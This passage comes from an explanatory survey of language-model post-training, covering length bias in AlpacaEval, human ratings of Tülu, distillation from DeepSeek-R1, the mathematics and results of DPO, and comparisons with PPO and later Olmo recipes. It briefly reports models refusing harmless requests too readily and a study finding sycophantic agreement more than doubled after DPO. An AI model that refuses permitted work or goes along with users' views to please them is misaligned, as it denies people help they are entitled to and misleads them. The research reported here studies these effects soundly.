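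Suppose two models are equally good, $\phi$ is 1, and one model's replies are one standard deviation longer. Since $\tanh(1) \approx 0.76$ and $\operatorname{logistic}(0.76) \approx 0.68$, the formula gives that model a win rate of 68%, which the correction reduces to 50%.

The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and that of Chatbot Arena, where users vote on anonymous replies, from 0.94 to 0.98. But that improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and other models could still gain from being wordy. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 ranged from 9.4% to 23.2% before the correction and from 21.6% to 33.8% after it, almost as wide a range. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the method needs both long and short replies from each model to estimate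 the effect of length, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check that it has both.

Some developers now guard against the same bias in training. For the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek built a set of 66,000 preference pairs in which the preferred and rejected replies were similar in length overall.

### What human raters preferred

The Tülu team encouraged its eighteen raters to look things up. The raters marked a reply as acceptable only if it answered the request, had no significant errors and didn't repeat itself. They also chose the more helpful of two replies, or called a tie. Wang (2025) reports in his doctoral thesis, *Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering General-Purpose Language Models*, that the raters accepted 79.8% of the 65-billion-parameter Tülu's replies to the 332 requests.

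| Model compared with the 65-billion Tülu | Its acceptable replies | Tülu better | Tie | Tülu worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.1% | 27.7% | 33.1% | 39.2% |
| Tülu, 7 billion | 68.7% | 45.2% | 31.9% | 22.8% |
| LLaMA, 65 billion, human-written mixture | 72.3% | 50.0% | 29.8% | 20.1% |

Raters judged Tülu's reply at least as good as ChatGPT's on 60.8% of requests. That is not far from the Berkeley study, where crowdworkers judged much smaller imitators at least as good as ChatGPT 70% of the time. Tülu's raters called ChatGPT's reply clearly better on 19.9% of requests and Tülu's clearly better on 7.2%.

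The last row of the table suggests that fixed-answer tests don't measure all of a model's ability. The two 65-billion-parameter models have almost the same average on those tests, 55.7 for V1 and 55.6 for the human-written mixture. Yet the raters preferred the V1 model by 50% to 20%. Their acceptance rate was also 7.5 points higher for its replies, and they weren't supposed to accept a well-written reply if it had significant errors. The distilled data probably made the model more useful in ways that the five tests don't measure, although the raters may also have liked its style.

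On AlpacaEval, the 7-billion-parameter Tülu beat the 65-billion-parameter model trained on human-written data, 48.6 to 43.4, but human raters accepted more of the larger model's replies. Wang and colleagues took this as evidence that comparing replies in pairs can hide a model's faults. However, the difference in acceptance is only 3.6 points, with a standard error of about 3.5.

To check consistency, Wang and colleagues had two people rate each of 119 examples. The raters agreed 84% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable, but two people who each accepted 80% of replies at random would agree 68% of the time. They agreed 72% of the time on which reply was better, counting half an agreement when only one rater called a tie. The team concluded that earlier studies with few examples might be unreliable.

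### Toxicity and refusals

On ToxiGen, the test for hateful text, some imitators did better than the models they learned from. ChatGPT gave toxic replies 27.7% of the time and GPT-4 10.6%. At 13 billion parameters, the rate was 2.5% for ShareGPT, 1.2% for GPT4-Alpaca and 0.1% for V1, compared with 82.6% for untuned LLaMA. Other distilled data left the rate above ChatGPT's, at 58.1% for Alpaca and 92.0% for Code-Alpaca. The base model also mattered, since at 7 billion parameters V1's rate was 10.6% on LLaMA, about a quarter of its rate on Llama 2.

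Gudibande and colleagues had also found that models produced less toxic output after imitation, and thought the models had learned to decline requests as ChatGPT does. According to Wang, the Tülu team suspected that its models had learned to refuse too readily, declining anything even moderately toxic, while OpenAI's models balanced refusal with helpfulness. The team didn't test how often its models refused harmless requests.

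Its TruthfulQA results give the idea some support. The 30-billion-parameter ShareGPT model gave truthful answers 81.4% of the time, slightly more often than ChatGPT's 79.2%. But a model can avoid saying anything false by declining to answer, and only 71.0% of the ShareGPT model's answers were informative, compared with 96.0% of ChatGPT's.

### Distilling reasoning since 2025

The strongest evidence against the Berkeley group's general claim came from DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on its output. The training method is much the same as in imitating a proprietary model, although R1's weights are public. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the distilled models did better than the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models. In DeepSeek's tests, the 32-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's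 o1-mini on every benchmark, according to DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*.

Others could get similar results. Hugging Face's *OpenR1 Distill 7B*, an open replication of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter version, scored 52.7 on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, compared with 51.3 for the original. On MATH-500, another mathematics test, it scored 89.0, compared with 93.5 for the original.

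Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, tested whether six of DeepSeek's distilled models had learned to reason like R1 or only to write at similar length. The distilled models averaged 90.0% accuracy over six sets of problems, compared with 85.7% for the instruction-tuned versions and 97.2% for R1. They wrote about as much as R1 overall, but they didn't learn when to think longer. R1 tended to write more on problems that took people longer to solve, with a correlation of 0.64. For the distilled models the correlation was 0.34, lower than the 0.53 for the versions without distillation.

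Hu and colleagues call this mimicry, but accuracy rose, and that matters more for the 2023 dispute. A model can solve more problems even if it doesn't divide its effort as R1 or a person would.

Style and ability are also harder to separate in reasoning than in chat. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that a distilled model used logical connectors and human-sounding expressions about as often as R1 did, and suggests that R1's style of reasoning is itself more effective. A model that copies the habit of checking calculations, for example, may catch errors. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) found internal features linked to self-reflection and checking calculations, some of them unique to the distilled models. The researchers could use these features to make a model think for longer or get to the point sooner, so distillation had changed more than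 the models' vocabulary.

Copying can still go wrong in the way the Berkeley group described. In *Marco-o1 v2* (2025), small distilled models sometimes repeated themselves or reconsidered for so long that they failed to give an answer. The researchers thought these models had copied the pattern of long reasoning without its logic.

The Berkeley group was therefore wrong to treat style as nearly all that imitation can teach, though it had allowed that better ways of collecting data might change the result. Its warning about broad chat data still holds. Its emphasis on base models has also held up well, since the Qwen and Llama models trained on R1's outputs were already strong. In Hu and colleagues' tests, distillation added 8.4 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1.1 for the 70-billion-parameter model, which was already at 95.3% and had little room to improve.

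The Tülu team was right that training on another model's outputs can bring large gains. Its explanation that the gains come from diversity has less support, because V1 never separated the effect of diversity from that of targeted data such as CoT. The gains from R1 were also uneven. Accuracy rose from 83.9% to 96.4% on syllogisms, but only from 64.8% to 67.1% on everyday judgments about cause and effect.

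## Scaling DPO to 70 billion parameters

In 2023 the standard way to train a model on preference pairs was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that needs a separate reward model. Ivison and colleagues chose direct preference optimization (DPO) because it was simpler to implement, and applied it to all three sizes of Tülu 2.

### How DPO replaces the reward model

With PPO, developers first train the reward model to give the preferred reply in each pair a higher score than the other. The language model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the language model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Writing replies during training is slow, and PPO usually needs yet another model to estimate what score to expect. The goal of this second stage is

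$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a request from the dataset $D$, $y$ is a reply, and $r(x,y)$ is its score. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the whole reply under the model in training, which has weights $\theta$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen copy of the instruction-tuned model from which training starts. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for that difference. Without a penalty, the model could learn to produce strange replies that the reward model scores too highly.

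Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, reached the same goal without a reward model or reinforcement learning. They started from the known solution to this problem:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The best model, $\pi^*$, takes each reply's original probability and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the score. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible reply, so it is far too expensive to compute. But the equation can also be solved for the score:

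$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every reply to a given request, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. That difference is all that the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of preferences, requires. It sets the chance that people prefer reply $y_w$ to reply $y_l$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Now let $s(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which is how far training has shifted a reply's log-probability. Putting the model in training in place of $\pi^*$ and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss:

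$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

$D$ now contains the preference pairs, with $y_w$ the preferred reply and $y_l$ the rejected one. The difference in the inner brackets, called the margin, measures how much more the model has shifted towards the preferred reply than towards the rejected one.

For one pair of replies with $\beta = 0.1$, the loss starts at $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$, because the model and its frozen copy are identical and the margin is 0. If training raises the log-probability of the preferred reply by 4 and lowers that of the rejected reply by 6, the margin becomes 10 and the loss falls to $-\log \sigma(0.1 \times 10) = 0.313$. The change in the text is smaller than it may seem, because a reply's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. In a 300-token reply, a change of 10 in log-probability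 averages about 3% in the probability of each token.

The size of each update is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta \times \text{margin})$, which is 0.5 at the start and 0.27 at a margin of 10. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a model could degenerate without this weighting. But the loss depends only on the margin. If the preferred reply's log-probability fell by 5 and the rejected reply's fell by 15, the loss would also be 0.313, even though the model had become less likely to write the preferred reply.

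### The recipe from Zephyr

Rafailov and colleagues had tested DPO only on models with up to 6 billion parameters. In October 2023, a team at Hugging Face used DPO to build Zephyr, a chat model, from the 7-billion-parameter base model Mistral 7B. Training took two to four hours on 16 A100 processors (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, *Zephyr*, 2023). Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, ahead of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model at 6.86. It still trailed the best open 70-billion-parameter models, and the team suggested that matching them might require DPO on larger models.

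It wasn't clear that the same settings would work there. Nobody had published a stable DPO run at 70 billion parameters, and larger models often need a lower learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The Tülu team had halved its own rate for instruction tuning at that size. For DPO, however, it used Zephyr's settings for all three models:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Preference data | UltraFeedback, filtered and reduced to pairs |
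| Passes over the data | 3 |
| Learning rate | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| $\beta$ | 0.1 |
| Pairs per update | 32 |

The learning rate is one twentieth of the rate for instruction tuning at 70 billion parameters. Ivison and colleagues considered such a low rate necessary for stable training, and were surprised that the recipe worked at every size. The 70-billion-parameter run took about seven days on 512 cores of Google's TPUv3 hardware. (The paper's appendix says 512 chips, which would be twice as much hardware.)

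UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 requests and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. The pool ranged from Alpaca to GPT-4. GPT-4 then scored all four replies together, from 1 to 5, for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To make pairs, the Zephyr team took the reply with the highest average score as preferred and one of the other three, chosen at random, as rejected. Always using the worst reply would have made the pairs less varied and the task easier.

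### Results at three sizes

DPO improved AlpacaEval scores at every size, while most other scores changed much less. The table shows each score before and after DPO.

| Test | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 73.9 → 85.1 | 78.9 → 89.5 | 86.6 → 95.1 |
| MT-Bench | 6.30 → 6.27 | 6.70 → 7.00 | 7.49 → 7.89 |
| MMLU | 50.4 → 50.7 | 55.4 → 55.3 | 67.3 → 67.8 |
| GSM8K | 34.0 → 34.5 | 46.0 → 49.5 | 73.0 → 71.5 |
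| BBH | 48.5 → 45.5 | 49.5 → 49.4 | 68.4 → 66.0 |
| Codex-Eval | 36.9 → 40.0 | 49.0 → 48.9 | 68.5 → 68.9 |
| TydiQA | 46.4 → 44.5 | 53.2 → 39.7 | 53.6 → 35.8 |
| ToxiGen (lower is better) | 7.0 → 0.5 | 1.7 → 1.1 | 0.5 → 0.2 |
| Average without MT-Bench | 54.7 → 56.3 | 61.5 → 61.6 | 73.8 → 72.1 |
| Length of AlpacaEval replies | 1,248 → 1,437 | 1,034 → 1,414 | 1,011 → 1,414 |

The AlpacaEval gains, from the smallest model to the largest, are 11.2, 10.6 and 8.5 points. The 13% average improvement in the paper's summary is relative to the starting scores. The gain in points shrinks with size partly because the larger models had less room to improve. DPO removed 43% of the smallest model's losses and ties against Davinci-003, and 63% of the largest model's.

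On MT-Bench, nearly half of the 70-billion-parameter model's improvement came from reasoning questions, where its score rose from 5.5 to 7.0. Its scores for information extraction and role-play each rose by almost a point. Coding and mathematics scores fell at all three model sizes.

The replies also became longer, by 40% at 70 billion parameters. The paper reports the same average length, 1,414, for the two larger models, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. Tülu 2+DPO's replies were still much shorter than those of some competitors, such as Zephyr, whose replies averaged 2,721. The paper gives no unit for length, but the figures are probably characters rather than tokens, because AlpacaEval's software counts characters.

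### The loss on TydiQA

Ivison and colleagues attributed the drop on TydiQA, a reading test in 11 languages, to mostly English training data. This is plausible but doesn't explain why the drop grew from 1.9 points at 7 billion parameters to 17.8 at 70 billion. After DPO, the largest model scored lowest of the three.

Longer answers may partly explain the drop in TydiQA scores. TydiQA measures the overlap between the model's answer and a short reference. If the reference has two words, an answer of just those two words gets full marks, while a ten-word sentence containing them gets only a third. After DPO, replies on AlpacaEval were 15%, 37% and 40% longer, from the smallest model to the largest, and the TydiQA losses follow the same order. The team didn't test whether the answers had become wrong or only wordier.

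This one test decides whether the 70-billion-parameter model's average rose or fell. For the average, the team counted the share of replies on ToxiGen that were not toxic:

$$\text{Before: } \frac{67.3 + 73.0 + 68.4 + 53.6 + 68.5 + 86.6 + 99.5}{7} = 73.8$$

$$\text{After: } \frac{67.8 + 71.5 + 66.0 + 35.8 + 68.9 + 95.1 + 99.8}{7} = 72.1$$

After DPO, the 70B model's average score falls by 1.7 points. Without TydiQA, the average rises by 1.0, from 77.2 to 78.2, but that gain depends on AlpacaEval. With both tests left out, the average falls from 75.3 to 74.8. DPO ran stably at this size and improved the model's chat replies as judged by GPT-4, but it didn't make the model better at the other tasks overall.

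### GPT-4 as both teacher and judge

GPT-4 provided the preference labels and also judged AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. DPO could therefore raise both scores by training Tülu 2 to match GPT-4's preferences, whether or not people share them. Human and GPT-4 preferences overlap only partly. When Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback alone, it agreed with human choices 66.8% of the time across four datasets, compared with 50% for random guessing.

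The AlpacaEval results warrant caution. The judge, GPT-4's June 2023 version, chose its own replies over Davinci-003's 91.2% of the time, less often than it chose Tülu 2+DPO's. On MT-Bench, where it graded replies individually, it gave its own 9.18 and Tülu's 7.89.

TruthfulQA doesn't rely on GPT-4 as judge, but the team couldn't use it here, because UltraFeedback contains all of its questions.

In a December 2023 post, Ivison and colleagues acknowledged that training on GPT outputs and then using GPT-4 as the judge might inflate the scores. They addressed this concern with results from Chatbot Arena, which uses votes from real users. LMSYS added the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2+DPO to the Arena, where it earned the same rating as the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and was the best open model tested. This is good evidence that people liked the model, but weaker evidence about the effect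 of DPO, because the team reported no Arena rating for Tülu 2 without DPO.

Ai2 later applied the same data and DPO settings to Llama 3.1. According to its *Model Card for Llama 3.1 Tulu V2+DPO 70B*, DPO raised the ordinary AlpacaEval score from 85.9 to 96.8. On the newer AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for length, the score rose from 13.2 to 24.8. Longer replies therefore don't explain the whole gain, although the judge was still a GPT-4 model. Scores on GSM8K and Codex-Eval also rose by about five points each, unlike in the original 70-billion-parameter run.

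The same model card gives some evidence on refusals, which the Tülu 2 paper had left for later work. At 70 billion parameters, DPO reduced the share of safe requests that the model refused from 13.6% to 9.2%, and the share of unsafe requests that it followed from 15.5% to 14.0%. At 8 billion parameters, the model refused fewer safe requests after DPO but followed more unsafe ones. Ai2's *Model Card for Tulu V2 DPO 70B* warns that the original model could produce problematic output, especially when a user asked for it.

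### DPO against PPO

The 2023 paper didn't compare DPO with PPO, but much of the same team did in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Starting from the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2, they trained models with both methods on five preference datasets, using at most 60,908 pairs from each. For PPO, they trained a reward model on the same pairs and took the requests from the same dataset. They tested all the models on 11 benchmarks.

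| Preference data | Average with DPO | Average with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. It led by 2.9 points in coding and 1.3 in reasoning, while DPO was 2.5 points better on truthfulness. PPO also led by 2.3 points on safety, but only because of the Chatbot Arena data, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four datasets, DPO was slightly safer on average.

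The choice of data mattered much more than the choice of method. Using only DPO, the team compared 14 preference datasets, and their average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. UltraFeedback was the best, and the version of it that averaged GPT-4's separate scores for each quality did better than the version that used a single overall score.

Replacing PPO's 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the average from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because GSM8K rose from 53 to 58. But when PPO was applied to Llama 3 with the larger reward model, adding more math and coding requests to the training set lowered the average from 65.8 to 58.9.

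TydiQA wasn't among the 11 benchmarks, so this comparison couldn't show whether PPO would have avoided DPO's largest loss.

In theory, DPO and the two-stage method used with PPO give the same result if the data are unlimited and the models can represent the right answer. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out what happens when these conditions fail. If the language model is too limited to represent the best behaviour but the reward model can represent the true scores, the two-stage method does at least as well as DPO. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as the two-stage method, and if both models are too limited, either method can do better.

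Limited data can also favour a separate reward model. Suppose that replies have $d$ measurable features but only $k$ of them affect people's preferences. For a simplified task with two-token replies, Shi and colleagues proved that, with $n$ preference pairs, the errors in the learned scores scale as

$$\text{reward model: } \frac{k \log d}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d}{n}$$

With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, $k \log d$ is about 69, so DPO's error would be about 14 times larger than the reward model's, ignoring constants. A reward model has to score only finished replies, while DPO has to build the preference into the probability of every token, which hides the fact that only a few features matter. The reward model's rate assumes an idealized fitting method, and a more practical one improves more slowly with extra data.

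Shi and colleagues cite the 2024 Tülu comparison as support. Their own experiments used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs. The reward model's advantage over DPO grew as the number of pairs fell.

### DPO in later open models

Despite PPO's small lead, Ai2 kept DPO for preference training in its next release. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) found that PPO without much tuning did slightly worse than DPO, though they thought more tuning might have put PPO ahead. A PPO run took about 28 hours on two machines, while a DPO run took about four hours on one.

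They instead used PPO for a new third stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this stage, a program checks each reply, for example by comparing its final number with the known answer to a mathematics problem. A correct reply earns 10 points and any other earns none, so this stage doesn't need a reward model.

The team also applied DPO to the 405-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3. Its average score was 77.5 after instruction tuning, 79.6 after DPO and 80.7 after the final stage. As in Tülu 2, chat scores gained most from DPO. DPO raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score from 30.4 to 49.8 but lowered the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 63.4 to 59.9. The final stage raised the MATH score to 67.3.

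Ai2 built preference pairs for *Olmo 3* without using a judge. It took the preferred replies from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion, assuming that the larger model's replies would usually be better. Further instruction tuning on the preferred replies alone lowered a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it from 70.3 to 72.9. The Olmo team suspected that the model had already learned from better examples and had nothing to gain by copying the preferred replies, but could still learn from how they differed from the rejected ones.

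In a separate test, *Olmo 3* compared the training stages that follow instruction tuning. The model averaged 70.1 after instruction tuning alone, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with reinforcement learning added and 74.1 with both. These are single runs, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

Pairs made this way can have side effects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophantic agreement, or going along with the user's view, more than doubled in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after DPO and remained high after reinforcement learning. Training only on the pairs from large and small models produced more sycophantic agreement than training only on pairs judged by a GPT model. Olmo 3's preference data contained 125,000 pairs of each kind.

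Reinforcement learning has meanwhile become a larger part of training. For a December 2025 update to *Olmo 3*, Ai2 ran the reinforcement learning stage for another 21 days on 224 processors. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model gained more than 5 points on AIME, a mathematics contest, and more than 20 on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions.

New open recipes in 2026 still include DPO, though not always at the same stage. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a 16-billion-parameter model trained with instruction tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning, the same order as in Tülu 3. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), the developers of the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 put reinforcement learning before DPO and finished with a further alignment stage. Ai2 has also released versions of Olmo 3 that skip instruction tuning and DPO and apply reinforcement learning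 directly to the base model.
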